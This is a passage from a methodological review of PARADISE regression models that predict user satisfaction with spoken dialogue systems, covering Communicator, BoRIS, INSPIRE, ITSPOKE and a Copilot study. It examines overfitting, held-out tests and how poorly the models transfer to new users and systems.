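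But an earlier check on the 2000 dialogues did not confirm the explanation. Walker, Passonneau and Boland removed the duration of system turns from the regression to see whether the amount of speech spent on flight information would replace it as a predictor. It did not, and the fit got worse. They concluded that they did not know why longer turns went with higher satisfaction. This matters for transfer because a new system might have long turns for some other reason, such as wordy error messages, and the equation would still predict higher satisfaction. In the 2001 data, removing turn duration lowers explained variance from 27% to 19%, and task completion becomes the most important predictor in its place.

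### Dialogue-act measures and the weight on duration

The standard measures record how many turns a system took and how long they lasted, but not what the system was doing in those turns. Walker, Passonneau and Boland wanted to distinguish requests for information from apologies or descriptions of flights, so they developed DATE (Dialogue Act Tagging for Evaluation), a scheme for labelling everything the systems said. Each utterance gets a label on three dimensions: the speech act (such as a request, an offer or an apology), the subject (the trip, the communication itself, or how to use the system), and the part of the task (such as the destination, the date or the hotel). For example, "And, what city are you flying to?" is a request about the trip and belongs to the destination part of the task.

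The systems filled in templates and had few ways of saying the same thing, so a program could label their utterances by matching them against a database of hand-labeled patterns. About 1,700 patterns covered nearly 23,000 utterances. Another program then totaled how much of each kind of utterance each dialogue contained.

When Walker, Passonneau and Boland added these measures to the regression for 2000, explained variance rose from 37% to 42%. (The 37% is for a version of the equation that uses word accuracy; the version with sentence accuracy explained 38%.) The 37% and 42% both measure fit to the training data, and the new equation has eight more predictors. With 662 dialogues, eight worthless predictors chosen in advance would raise R² by only about 0.8 percentage points on average, too little to explain the gain. However, the eight were selected from a longer list of candidates, so chance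 could have contributed more than that.

Many of the useful measures seem to show how far a dialogue got. A system usually asks for the travel date only after it has understood the origin and destination, and it acknowledges a car booking only after the user has accepted a flight. Walker, Passonneau and Boland point out that a caller whose system hangs up immediately should be less satisfied than one who fails to get the destination across, and that caller should be less satisfied than one who explains the whole trip but can't complete the booking. The three-level measure of task completion puts all three callers in the same category.

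Adding the new measures also changed the weight on duration from −0.15 to −0.31, although the dialogues and satisfaction scores were the same. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that satisfaction has a correlation of −0.15 with duration and 0.40 with the number of subtasks completed, and that duration and completed subtasks have a correlation of 0.35, since getting further takes time. If duration is the only predictor, its standardised weight is −0.15. With completed subtasks also in the equation, it is

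(−0.15 − 0.35 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.35²) = −0.33

In the first equation, duration represents both wasted time, which users dislike, and progress, which they like, and the two effects partly cancel out. The second equation has a separate measure of progress, so its weight on duration mainly reflects wasted time.

The same thing may have happened between the two years. If long system turns are a sign of progress, their large positive weight in 2001 would leave duration with a large negative one. Walker and colleagues suggest instead that duration became more important because users were completing more of their tasks. Both explanations could be partly right, but the change on the 2000 dialogues shows that the weight on duration can double without any change in what users want, so we can't conclude from −0.15 and −0.44 that callers in 2001 cared three times as much about time. The instability still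 matters to anyone using an equation to choose between designs, because a change that completes more trips but makes calls longer could score well on the 2000 equation and badly on the 2001 one.

### Recognition errors did less damage in 2001

The systems also changed between the evaluations. Sanders and Le, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examined how speech recognition affected the eight systems that took part in both years. They measured recognition by word error rate, the number of words that the recogniser inserted, left out or got wrong, divided by the number the user spoke. The average rate fell from 26.4% to 22.5%, even though the 2001 callers and their phones made recognition harder.

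Word errors also did less harm in 2001 than in 2000. In 2000, a 10-percentage-point increase in word error rate went with an 8.4-point drop in user-reported task completion (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 10). In 2001, the drop was 4.7 points (3.7 to 5.7). The two intervals do not overlap. Sanders and Le credit the developers with finding better ways to complete tasks despite errors.

The improvement is less clear when annotators rather than users judge completion. By their judgements, the effect fell from 9.1 to 6.7 points, but most of the change came from calls with very high error rates. Among calls with error rates between 2% and 55%, the effects were 8.8 and 8.1 points, too close to count as a real difference. The users' reports for 2001 are also imperfect, because confusing instructions made the early answers unreliable and Sanders and Le replaced those from before July with annotators'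 judgements. The safest conclusion is that the systems got better at completing tasks despite very poor recognition, and they may have improved on ordinary calls too.

The relation between errors and satisfaction changed as well. In 2001, people's willingness to use a system regularly hardly depended on the word error rate until the rate passed 35%, and 80% of calls were below that. Sanders and colleagues found stronger correlations in the 2000 data. At error rates up to 30%, people were also less willing to use the system regularly in 2001 than in 2000. The harder trips could explain this, or frequent travellers may have had higher standards. Predictions of willingness based on error rates in the 2000 dialogues would have been too high for the 2001 systems.

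Speech recognition did not dominate this evaluation, though Bruninghaus had wondered whether it dominated evaluations in this period. Sanders and Le selected a large set of calls for each system with an average word error rate of about 21%, and the systems still differed in how many tasks users completed and how willing users were to return. Sanders and Le think much of the difference came from the quality of dialogue handling, including how well a system repaired misunderstandings. The standard measures did not capture this quality, so a regression based on them could not predict its effect in a new system.

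### Predicting held-out dialogues

Walker, Passonneau and Boland had said that their models still needed a test on unseen data. Hastie, Prasad and Walker, in *Automatic Evaluation*, carried out one such test on the 2001 dialogues. They grew a regression tree on a random 80% of them (994 dialogues) and predicted satisfaction in the remaining 248. They report R² as the squared correlation, which ignores errors in level:

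| Measures given to the tree | R² with task completion from users' reports | R² with task completion predicted by a program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic logfile measures | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Automatic logfile measures and dialogue acts | 0.376 | 0.234 |

Hastie and colleagues describe the first kind of task completion as hand-labelled, but it is the 2001 measure, which combines the user's report with the requirements of the trip. Someone who wants to avoid a survey would not have that report. The second column is closer to that person's situation, because a program inferred from the system's dialogue acts whether the user had booked a flight. With that measure, the tree explained less than a quarter of the variance.

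The gain from dialogue acts is small in both columns. In *What's the Trouble*, a second paper on the same test, Hastie, Prasad and Walker found that a rise in correlation from 0.438 to 0.472 was not statistically significant with this many test dialogues. The change from 0.35 to 0.376 corresponds to a smaller rise in correlation, from 0.595 to 0.614. So the held-out dialogues give only weak support to the five-point gain on the 2000 training data.

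The tree did better on held-out dialogues than the linear equation did on its own training data, where the equation explained 27% of the variance. The tree had more information, including the type of phone and how many times the user had called before. It could also treat long calls differently depending on what the user had achieved. One version in the second paper predicts a satisfaction score of 15.2 for a call with more than 79 turns on the task if the user arranged a car or hotel as well as a flight, but 11.6 if not.

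A developer who can transcribe only some calls would find more problematic ones by using predictions this accurate than by choosing at random. Hastie and colleagues counted a call as problematic if its satisfaction score was below 12, and about 27% of the test calls were. When task completion came from users' reports, the tree found 54.5% of the problematic calls, and two thirds of the calls it picked out were problematic.

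Like the pooled test on ELVIS, TOOT and ANNIE, this test measures how well a model predicts more calls to the same systems, not calls to a new one. A random split puts, on average, about 124 dialogues from each of the eight systems in the training data and 31 in the test data. The tree has usually been trained on other calls by the same people, too. If a held-out call comes from someone who made four calls, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training data is about 99%. For someone who made ten calls, it is practically 100%.

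Dialogue-act measures make it easier for a tree to distinguish the pooled systems. Not all the Communicator systems gave prices, for instance, so a question about prices partly identifies the system. A tree that learned to predict low scores whenever that question was missing could be wrong about a new system that leaves out prices but is otherwise excellent.

In this case the average differences between systems were probably not much help. When Walker and colleagues compared average satisfaction across the eight systems, their analysis of variance gave an F of 8.235. For eight systems and 1,242 dialogues, the share of variance that lies between systems is therefore

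(7 × 8.235) / (7 × 8.235 + 1,234) = 0.045

The system a person called explained only 4.5% of the variance in satisfaction, so most of what the tree predicted must have been differences between calls to the same system. But the measures could still relate to satisfaction differently from one system to another. On a system with clear, friendly error messages, for example, each apology might reduce satisfaction less than it did on the other seven.

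Researchers could have used the data to test directly whether a model carries over to another system. They could have fitted a regression to seven systems, predicted satisfaction with the eighth, and repeated this until each system had been left out once. None of the Communicator papers discussed here reports such a test for satisfaction, or reports training a satisfaction model on the 2000 data and testing it on the 2001 data. A test across the two years would have been harder, because researchers would first have had to define task completion the same way for both.

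Hastie and colleagues did test the program that labels dialogue acts across years. The pattern matcher from 2000 could label only 60% of what the systems said in 2001, because the developers had added new phrases and vocabulary. The team had to label another 800 patterns by hand. They also describe a machine-learning tagger that was 98.5% accurate when trained and tested on dialogues from 2000, but only 71.8% accurate on those from 2001. Adding 3,000 labelled utterances from 2001 to its training data raised this to 93.8%. A satisfaction regression that relied on the old tagger would have used wrong counts for many dialogue acts in 2001, even if its weights had still been right.

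## BoRIS and INSPIRE: large losses on unseen users and systems

Möller, Engelbrecht and colleagues tested regressions on BoRIS and INSPIRE and got much worse results than Walker and colleagues had with ELVIS, TOOT and ANNIE. For users outside the training data, explained variance fell by half on one system and by about two thirds on the other. Engelbrecht and Möller argued that this matters less than it seems, because evaluators seldom need to know what one person thought of one call. They need averages, and the predicted averages were close to the real ones. This argument is reasonable for new users of a system already in the training data, but much less convincing for a new system.

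### A restaurant guide and a smart home

BoRIS is a phone service from Ruhr University Bochum that helps callers find a restaurant in or near the city. INSPIRE, from an EU-funded project, lets people control a television, a video recorder, lamps, blinds and other devices by voice. Both work in German. Compagnoni (2011) reanalysed data from both systems in *Development of Prediction Models for the Quality of Spoken Dialogue Systems*, the master's dissertation that contains *Prediction Models*. He had researched the subject at Deutsche Telekom Laboratories, where Engelbrecht and Möller worked.

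Another of its chapters, *Experiment*, describes how the systems work. A BoRIS caller can specify the type of food, location, price range, day and time. The system picks out keywords, searches a database of about 170 restaurants and reads out at most three names and addresses at a time. If nothing matches, it offers to change the request but doesn't explain what went wrong.

Researchers tested both systems in Wizard-of-Oz experiments. For BoRIS, a hidden person typed what the caller said, and a program added recognition errors to the text. The researchers had measured which words a real recogniser confused with which, so the program could imitate its mistakes at any error rate they chose. INSPIRE needed a hidden typist because its recogniser had too little training data to work well.

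Forty people made five calls each to BoRIS, which gave 197 usable dialogues. Their tasks were shown as drawings so that they would not simply repeat the wording of the instructions. The experimenters compared ten versions of the system, which differed in recognition accuracy, voice (synthetic or recorded) and how the system confirmed what it had heard. *Quantifying the impact of system characteristics on perceived quality dimensions* (Moller and Skowronek, 2003) describes an experiment of this kind, intended to find out what affects users' opinions before a service opens to the public. In the INSPIRE experiment that Engelbrecht and Möller analysed, people worked through three scenarios of 9 to 11 tasks each, with a target word accuracy of 60%, 73%, 86% or 100%.

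Users filled in a long questionnaire after each dialogue, with 37 statements in INSPIRE's case. Engelbrecht and Möller predicted only the first answer, a rating of overall quality on a continuous scale with five labelled points. The AT&T group had predicted the sum of all the answers. A single answer is probably harder to predict, because random variation in individual answers partly cancels out in a sum.

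Compagnoni's results for BoRIS suggest that predicting an average of several answers instead of a single rating makes a small difference. In *Results and Statistic Analysis*, he used the same nine measures to predict the overall rating and the average of callers' answers to the questions asked after each call. R² on the training data was 0.160 for the single rating and 0.211 for the average. For people left out of the training data, it was −0.027 and 0.034 respectively.

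### Predictions for people outside the training data

For both systems, Engelbrecht and Möller predicted each user's ratings from a regression fitted to everyone else's. The remaining error in the table is again √(1 − R²), here for the left-out users. It could again be too low if the reported R² is a squared correlation.

| System | Dialogues | Users | R² on training data | R² on left-out users | Remaining error |
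| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INSPIRE | 84 | 28 | 0.580 | 0.202 | 89% |
| BoRIS | 197 | 40 | 0.466 | 0.235 | 87% |

The fit to the training data looks at least as good as in the American studies. But the regressions reduced the typical error for a new user by only 11% to 13%. Engelbrecht and Möller acknowledge that Walker and colleagues did better on independent data. Walker's test on ELVIS was easier in one respect, because she held out dialogues rather than people.

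Overfitting probably explains part of the loss. Engelbrecht and Möller had very many interaction parameters to choose from and few dialogues. Ten predictors unrelated to satisfaction would, on average, account for 12% of the variance in 84 ratings by chance, but only 5% in 197. This may be why INSPIRE, the smaller data set, has both the better fit and the larger loss.

Compagnoni's work on BoRIS shows the effect directly. He added predictors to a regression one by one, testing each version on left-out users:

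| Number of predictors | R² on training data | R² on left-out users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (number of turns) | 0.121 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.160 | −0.027 |

The number of turns alone predicted new users' ratings as well as any larger set of measures did. Each addition of measures improved the regression's fit to the training data or left it about the same, so an evaluator who chose predictors by that fit would have used all nine. That version predicted new users' ratings worst, and was less accurate than predicting the average rating for every user.

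But using fewer predictors would not have solved the whole problem. None of the regressions in this table reached half of the 0.235 that Engelbrecht and Möller got on BoRIS. The standard measures seem to contain only a little information about what a particular new user will think of a particular call.

Compagnoni suspected that the regression worked for some types of user and not others. For each of 23 INSPIRE users, he calculated the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across their dialogues. The correlations ranged from −1 to 0.999, and in *Conclusions and future work* he suggests that age or experience with dialogue systems might explain the differences. But each user had only about three dialogues, and with three points, about 29% of correlations between unrelated numbers should be beyond ±0.9. That would be six or seven of the 23 users, and the actual number was seven.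 Twelve of the correlations were positive and eleven negative, so they give no sign that the regression could predict which of their own dialogues users liked best.

The results for BoRIS were better. Compagnoni used a neural network, which is more flexible than a linear regression, and most people made five calls. The correlation was positive for 30 of the 38 left-out people, when chance would give about 19. Even so, the network's predictions were off by an average of 0.57 points on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.63 for predicting the overall average for every call.

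### Single ratings and averages

Engelbrecht and Möller call the accurate prediction of single ratings "a Sisyphus task". Two people can rate almost identical calls differently because one is stricter or reads the scale differently. To predict every rating perfectly, a model would have to account for these differences, which the evaluator doesn't care about. Ordinary user tests average them out over many people.

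They therefore repeated the original experiments' analyses with predicted ratings instead of real ones and checked whether an evaluator would have reached the same conclusions.

| Comparison | Users' ratings | Predicted ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition accuracy, INSPIRE | Fall steeply below 73% | Same pattern, but the average turns positive at a different accuracy |
| Recognition accuracy, BoRIS | Fall below 80%, no gain above it | Same pattern, slightly too high |
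| Voice, BoRIS | Much lower for the synthetic voice; the two human speakers also differ | Much lower for the synthetic voice; no difference between the human speakers |
| Confirmation strategy, BoRIS | No significant difference (p = 0.89) | No significant difference (p = 0.09, or 0.08 for left-out users) |

An invented example shows how such accurate averages are compatible with a low R². Suppose that half the users get a good version of a system, which they rate 3 on average, and half a bad version, which they rate 2. Within each group, ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A regression predicts exactly 3 for every user of the good version and exactly 2 for every user of the bad one. It gets both averages right. But the difference between versions contributes only 0.25 to the variance in ratings and the differences between people contribute 1, so R² is

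0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20

This is almost the same as the 0.202 for INSPIRE, so a regression that is perfect for comparing versions of a system can have an R² of 0.2.

It can also come from a bad one. Part of the error in a single prediction varies from call to call, and the rest is the same for every call made under the same conditions. If the first part has a standard deviation of σ and is independent between calls, averaging n calls reduces it to σ/√n. INSPIRE's 84 dialogues are spread over four levels of accuracy, or about 21 per level, so averaging would shrink an error of 0.89 points in single predictions to about 0.19. The reduction is smaller if several calls come from the same strict or generous person. Averaging does not reduce the second part.

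The regression's errors for the two human speakers on BoRIS are of the second kind. Callers preferred one voice to the other, but a measure such as the number of turns hardly depends on how pleasant a voice is. The regression therefore made much the same error on every call with a given speaker, and more calls would not have corrected it. Ratings of calls with the synthetic voice may have been easier to predict because one of the measures identified that voice. *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts* (Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller, 2010), a later study that reused the BoRIS data, includes the percentage of recorded speech among its measures. If the earlier regression also had this measure, it could distinguish synthetic from recorded voices but not one recorded speaker from another.

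The result for confirmation is weaker support than it appears. Engelbrecht and Möller treat the prediction as successful because neither the ratings nor the predictions differ significantly between strategies. But the F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, was 0.02 for the ratings and 2.88 for the predictions on the training data. Predictions vary less than ratings because they leave out most of the differences between people, but that would only about double F here. If half the calls used each strategy, the F values correspond to a difference between strategies of about 0.02 standard deviations in the ratings and 0.17 in the predictions. The regression predicted a small effect where there was almost none, and with twice as many calls that effect would probably have been significant.

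### The conditions were already in the training data

Engelbrecht and Möller found that the predicted averages were about as accurate for left-out users as for the training data, despite the large difference in R². They conclude that the regression is not dramatically less accurate on unseen data, but this is true only of unseen people. When they left out one BoRIS caller, the other 39 had still used the system with the same synthetic voice, confirmation strategies and levels of recognition accuracy, so there were still plenty of ratings for estimating how each condition affected users' opinions.

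A large change in the averages would be surprising under these circumstances. When a least-squares regression includes a constant term, its errors on the training data average zero, both overall and within any group that one of the predictors marks. If a predictor marks the calls with a synthetic voice, for example, the predicted average for those calls equals the actual average. Leaving out one person in 40 changes the weights only slightly. The predictions for that person's calls are then a little too high if the person is a strict rater and a little too low if the person is a generous one. These changes lower R², which counts every error separately, but they largely cancel in the average for a condition.

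Engelbrecht and Möller did not run the harder test of fitting the regression without the synthetic-voice calls and checking whether it predicted the drop in ratings. Their results support using a regression to reduce the number of surveys when new people call a system whose variants users have already rated. A developer who has added a new voice or built a different system needs evidence that the predicted averages are right under conditions absent from the training data.

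### From one system or experiment to another

Most of the existing evidence suggests that PARADISE models carry over poorly when the users or the system change. In the two experiments that Möller reported in 2005, accuracy depended on both the user group and the system configuration, so a model could fail on a new version of its own system or on the same system with a different kind of user.

Engelbrecht and colleagues cite *Predicting the quality and usability of spoken dialogue services* (Möller, Engelbrecht and Schleicher, 2008) as showing that accuracy "decreases drastically" on data from an independent experiment or system, and contrast it with the success of Walker, Kamm and Litman. They add that earlier results had made the relations between measures and ratings look so diverse that such predictions would need far more data.

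Compagnoni's dissertation has figures for the same two systems. His predictors were the numbers of turns, inappropriate system replies, and user utterances that the system interpreted correctly. He fitted a regression to data from BoRIS or from one of two INSPIRE experiments, then used it to predict overall quality in the others. The last column below is 1 − SSE/SST minus a small deduction for the number of predictors, at most about 0.06 here.

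| Training data | Test data | Correlation | Squared correlation | Adjusted R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoRIS | INSPIRE 1 | 0.385 | 0.15 | 0.435 |
| BoRIS | INSPIRE 2 | 0.512 | 0.26 | 0.185 |
| INSPIRE 1 | INSPIRE 2 | 0.369 | 0.14 | −0.32 |
| INSPIRE 2 | INSPIRE 1 | 0.399 | 0.16 | −0.34 |
| INSPIRE 1 | BoRIS | 0.322 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| INSPIRE 2 | BoRIS | 0.352 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The R² of 0.435 in the first row must be a mistake. The squared correlation ignores errors in level and spread, so R² cannot exceed it, and here it is only 0.15. Compagnoni concludes from this row that the BoRIS regression explains 43% of the variance on INSPIRE, and suggests that BoRIS is the better system to train on because it has more dialogues. Only the second row supports that suggestion. The error is also a reason to treat the other figures with some caution.

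If the reported correlations are right, the regressions kept most of their ability to rank dialogues. The predictions of regressions trained on INSPIRE, a smart-home system, had correlations of 0.322 and 0.352 with the BoRIS ratings. For a regression with the same three measures trained on other BoRIS callers, the correlation was 0.310. INSPIRE data were therefore as useful for ranking BoRIS calls as data from BoRIS itself, although neither was very useful. This comparison slightly overstates how well the regressions transfer, because Compagnoni chose the three measures for their correlations with the ratings in all the data sets, including the test sets.

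The predictions of level did much worse, most clearly between the two INSPIRE experiments. When trained on either experiment and tested on the other, the regression did worse than predicting the test group's average rating for everyone. The system had hardly changed between the experiments. The developers slightly adjusted the prompts and vocabulary, and replaced the on-screen film of a person's head with a sock puppet because the lips in the film had not matched the speech. But the experiments took place at different sites with different people, and Compagnoni's labels, "free" and "formal" Wizard-of-Oz, suggest that the hidden typists may have worked differently too.

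The gap between the squared correlation and R² gives an estimate of the error in level. From the first INSPIRE experiment to the second, the gap is about 0.4 after removing the deduction for predictors. If all of it comes from level, the average prediction was too high or too low by √0.4, or about 0.63 standard deviations of the ratings. An error in spread could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the predictions varied as much as the ratings, which is unlikely with a regression this weak. An evaluator using these predictions to decide whether users liked the second version better than the first could easily have got the wrong answer, and averaging over more calls would not have helped.

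## A weather service, a physics tutor and a software assistant: which measures predict satisfaction when the system changes

A larger change than the one between the two INSPIRE experiments can change which measures predict satisfaction. When researchers at the University of Ljubljana let a program take over decisions that a person had been making in their weather service, the regressions for the two versions shared no predictors. For an American physics tutor, regressions failed to predict satisfaction among new students but did much better at predicting learning. In a 2026 study of an AI assistant for programmers, longer replies were associated with lower satisfaction, the opposite of the pattern in the DARPA Communicator data. Only the tutor study reports tests on people outside the training data, so the other two provide evidence about the regression weights but not about how well the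 models predict new users' satisfaction.

### Who chose the weather service's replies

Hajdinjak and Mihelič ran two Wizard-of-Oz experiments with a telephone service for weather forecasts. In both, a hidden person interpreted what callers said. In the first, with 76 users, that person also decided how the service replied. In the second, with 68 users, a newly written dialogue manager did. Callers had to find out a particular forecast and then deal with a situation designed to prompt follow-up questions. They could also ask anything else they liked. Afterwards they answered the eight-question survey.

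Because a hidden person listened to the callers, speech recognition errors did not affect the results. Hajdinjak and Mihelič argue that these errors affect users so strongly that they hide the influence of other measures, which is close to what Bruninghaus suspected. κ averaged 0.94 in the first experiment and 0.98 in the second, falling short of 1 because of typing errors and unauthorised corrections. That left 24 other candidate measures. Six were new and concerned the weather data, which were sparse and kept changing. They recorded how often, and in what share of its moves, the service gave data, said that it had none, or directed the caller to data it did have.

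Hajdinjak and Mihelič chose predictors by backward elimination, which starts with all the candidates and removes them one at a time until any further removal would noticeably worsen the fit. When a person managed the dialogue, the result was

Predicted satisfaction = −0.69·N(no-data replies) − 0.16·N(redirections)

and when the program managed it, the result was

Predicted satisfaction = −0.30·N(checks) + 0.18·N(κ) − 0.23·N(time)

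No-data replies and redirections are counts. "Checks" is the share of the service's moves that checked something from earlier in the dialogue, and "time" is the average time per task.

After Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about 10% of the data as outliers, R² was 0.58 for the human-managed version and 0.26 for the automated one. With all the data included, it was 0.44 and 0.18. The lower figures are the better guide to practice, because someone predicting the satisfaction of new callers can't know in advance which of them will be outliers.

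Nearly all of the fit for the human-managed version came from the no-data replies. With standardised measures, the weights and R² have to satisfy

0.69² + 0.16² + 2 × 0.69 × 0.16 × r = 0.58

where r is the correlation between the two counts. This makes r about 0.35, and leaving out the redirections would then have lowered R² by 0.16² × (1 − 0.35²), or only about 0.02.

In the automated version, no-data replies were no longer an important predictor of satisfaction. The clearest figures are for a shorter satisfaction score, which sums the four answers that Hajdinjak and Mihelič thought reflected the dialogue manager and that a regression could predict reasonably well. Again the two equations shared no predictor, and every predictor in the human-managed equation had a p-value above 0.1 in the automated version. If these p-values come from simple correlations, then with about 61 callers left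 after the removal of outliers, the correlation between no-data replies and satisfaction was below 0.21, so these replies explained at most 4.5% of the variance. Hajdinjak and Mihelič did not apply the human-managed equation unchanged to the automated version, but it relied so heavily on no-data replies that it would almost certainly have predicted satisfaction badly.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič consider two explanations for the difference between the equations. The first is that the survey answers do measure the dialogue manager's performance, and the equations differ because the dialogue was managed differently in the two experiments. The second is that the answers are poor measures because people interpret the questions differently, as Hone and Graham had warned. Hajdinjak and Mihelič prefer the first explanation because the changes in significance were so large. It is the more convincing one,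 since differences in interpretation should have weakened the predictors in both experiments.

The correlations between the measures also support it. In the human-managed version, the share of moves that gave data correlated at −0.8 with the share that reported no data. In the automated version, it instead had a strong negative correlation with redirections (−0.7). So when callers could not get what they asked for, the hidden person seems usually to have told them so, whereas the program more often offered them something else. Hajdinjak and Mihelič conclude that the program's consistent redirection did not put callers off.

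However, the individual answers may not measure what their wording suggests. In the human-managed version, the number of no-data replies was the strongest predictor of five answers, including whether the service was easy to understand and whether it had understood the caller. Since a missing forecast doesn't make a voice less clear, callers seem to have marked everything down when they didn't get their forecast, much as Communicator users marked down the voice after a bad call.

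Much of the fit of the equation for the automated version may also be due to chance. If 20 candidate measures were unrelated to satisfaction and to each other, the three that fit best in a sample of 68 callers would together explain about 15% of the variance on average. The real regression explained 18% before outliers were removed. There is therefore much better evidence that the no-data effect disappeared than that the measures that replaced it are important.

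### Satisfaction and learning with a physics tutor

Forbes-Riley and Litman (2006), in *Modelling User Satisfaction and Student Learning in a Spoken Dialogue Tutoring System*, did test their regressions on new people. Their system was ITSPOKE, a physics tutor at the University of Pittsburgh. A student types a short essay answering a question, such as whether a light car or a heavy truck experiences the greater force when they collide on ice. ITSPOKE analyses the essay, discusses its mistakes aloud with the student, and then has the student revise it.

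The students had taken no college physics. They read some background material, took a test, worked through five problems with ITSPOKE and then took a similar test. In 2003, 20 students did this with a synthetic voice. In 2005, 28 students heard a recorded voice and 29 a synthetic one, and both groups used an improved speech recogniser. The 2005 students also filled in a survey almost identical to the Communicator one. Their total scores ranged from 9 to 24 out of 25 and did not differ significantly between the two voices.

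Forbes-Riley and Litman had 25 candidate measures. Thirteen, such as time, numbers of turns and words, recognition errors and rejected utterances, would suit any spoken dialogue system. The other twelve were specific to tutoring. Nine of these described how many of the student's answers were correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the other three were the number of essays and the two test scores. Each student had one value per measure for the whole session, so a regression used data from 28 or 29 students, or about 14 when Forbes-Riley and Litman split a group in half.

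They used the same training and test groups to predict satisfaction and learning. For learning, they predicted the final test score and always included the first test score in the equation, so that the other measures had to account for improvement.

| Training students (2005) | Test students (2005) | Satisfaction: training R² | Satisfaction: test R² | Learning: training R² | Learning: test R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
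| Recorded voice | Synthetic voice | 0.274 | 0.001 | 0.556 | 0.636 |
| Synthetic voice | Recorded voice | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.736 | 0.472 |
| Recorded voice, half 1 | Recorded voice, half 2 | 0.335 | 0.137 | 0.840 | 0.128 |
| Recorded voice, half 2 | Recorded voice, half 1 | 0.443 | 0.079 | 0.575 | 0.485 |
| Synthetic voice, half 1 | Synthetic voice, half 2 | 0.455 | 0.051 | 0.580 | 0.556 |
| Synthetic voice, half 2 | Synthetic voice, half 1 | 0.685 | 0.227 | 0.855 | 0.384 |

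Models of learning carried over much better than models of satisfaction. The six satisfaction regressions were close to useless on new students and had almost no predictors in common. One used the number of incorrect answers and essays, another the number of student turns, and a third the ratio of student turns to tutor turns.

The last four rows seem to support Forbes-Riley and Litman's expectation of better results when training and test students used the same version, but the test groups in those rows are only half as large, and squared correlations tend to be higher by chance in smaller groups. The figures probably are squared correlations, since none is negative, and regressions this poor would often score below zero on 1 − SSE/SST. The squared correlation between two unrelated sets of numbers averages 1/(n − 1), which is about 0.08 for 14 students and 0.04 for 29. The four same-version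 results average 0.12, not far above chance, and even the highest, 0.227, would not be significant at the 5% level.

The change of voice can't explain the failure, because the regressions also failed on students who had heard the same voice. Forbes-Riley and Litman suggest that one survey after five dialogues may be too coarse a measure. They also note that designers build tutors to teach rather than to please users, and that earlier research had found features of tutoring that were associated with more learning but not with more satisfaction. The coarse survey can't be the whole explanation, because learning also had only one score per student.

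This comparison somewhat favours the learning regressions, because they included the first test score, and students who know more physics at the start tend to know more at the end whatever the tutor does. If the two test scores had a correlation of 0.6, for example, the first would explain 36% of the variance in the second without any information about the dialogue. The satisfaction regressions had no equivalent, such as an earlier rating that would show whether a student tended to give high ratings. Forbes-Riley and Litman report no regression with the first test score alone, so it is unclear how much the dialogue measures helped to predict learning in new students.

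Their tests with the 2003 group say more about what disrupts transfer. They trained learning regressions on two of the three groups and tested them on the remaining one:

| Training students | Test students | Training R² | Test R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded voice 2005 and synthetic voice 2003 | Synthetic voice 2005 | 0.413 | 0.586 |
| Both 2005 groups | Synthetic voice 2003 | 0.621 | 0.237 |
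| Synthetic voice 2005 and 2003 | Recorded voice 2005 | 0.590 | 0.244 |

They attribute the high figure of 0.586 to similarity, because the 2003 students had heard the same synthetic voice as the test students and the recorded-voice students came from the same population. But training on the recorded-voice students alone had given a better prediction for the same test group, 0.636, so adding the 2003 students made it slightly worse. Adding them also reduced the figure for recorded-voice students from 0.472 to 0.244. The year therefore seems to have mattered more than the voice. The 2003 students were recruited differently and used an older recogniser, so the change could be due to the users, the system or both.

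Adding more measures did not reliably improve predictions. An annotator labelled students' turns for certainty and for frustration or anger, which gave 25 more candidate measures. The data were sufficient to test these only for predicting learning. When Forbes-Riley and Litman trained on the 2003 group and tested on 17 of the recorded-voice students, the new measures raised test R² from 0.340 to 0.411. When they swapped the two groups, the new measures raised training R² from 0.609 to 0.835 but lowered test R² from 0.164 to 0.127. Overfitting is hard to avoid with 50 candidate measures and 17 students.

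None of the six satisfaction regressions used either test score, although both were available. With 28 students, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so a modest relation between learning and satisfaction could have gone undetected, but a strong one should have shown up. A developer who used predicted satisfaction to choose between two versions of the tutor would have had little reason to expect the chosen version to teach more physics.

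### A software assistant whose users accepted its mistakes

In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of what users were told with their satisfaction. An NFR, or non-functional requirement, concerns a quality of a whole program, such as security, rather than one particular function. The team drew up 148 NFRs from HIPAA, the US law that protects medical information. They hired 49 programmers to discuss these with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that answers in text, and to work out whether a medical records program called iTrust met them. After removing 15 poor-quality responses, the team had 34 dialogues.

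For each requirement, the programmers rated how much they agreed with Copilot on three points: how well iTrust met the requirement, why, and where the relevant code was. Two experts had prepared reference answers to the same questions.

| Part of the answer | Users' average agreement (out of 4) | Score against the experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well iTrust met the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 |
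| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location of the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

Users agreed with 91–94% of the answers. One requirement was that the program have procedures for creating passwords. Copilot pointed to the code for resetting passwords instead, and the participant strongly agreed with this answer.

The scores in the last column are not percentages of correct answers, so the gap between 91% and 20% or 52% is only a rough comparison. The scores for requirement level and code location are F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of what Copilot gave was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave). The reasoning score is a BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are and can give a middling score to a sound explanation in different words. The F1 of 0.203 for code location also looks wrong, because the reported precision of 0.151 and recall of 0.142 would give about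 0.146. Correcting this would widen the gap. The F1 of 0.381 for the main question is low enough to show that users often agreed with wrong assessments.

The programmers also filled in a PARADISE survey. Satisfaction averaged 31 points, and the scores ranged from 20 to 37. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues started with 21 predictors and 32 dialogues, and backward elimination left three:

Predicted satisfaction = −0.583·N(words per reply) − 0.485·N(given data) + 0.422·N(proactive turns)

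"Given data" is the number of turns in which Copilot supplied information, and proactive turns are those in which it took the initiative. The team advises designers to be concise and proactive, and to avoid overloading users with information.

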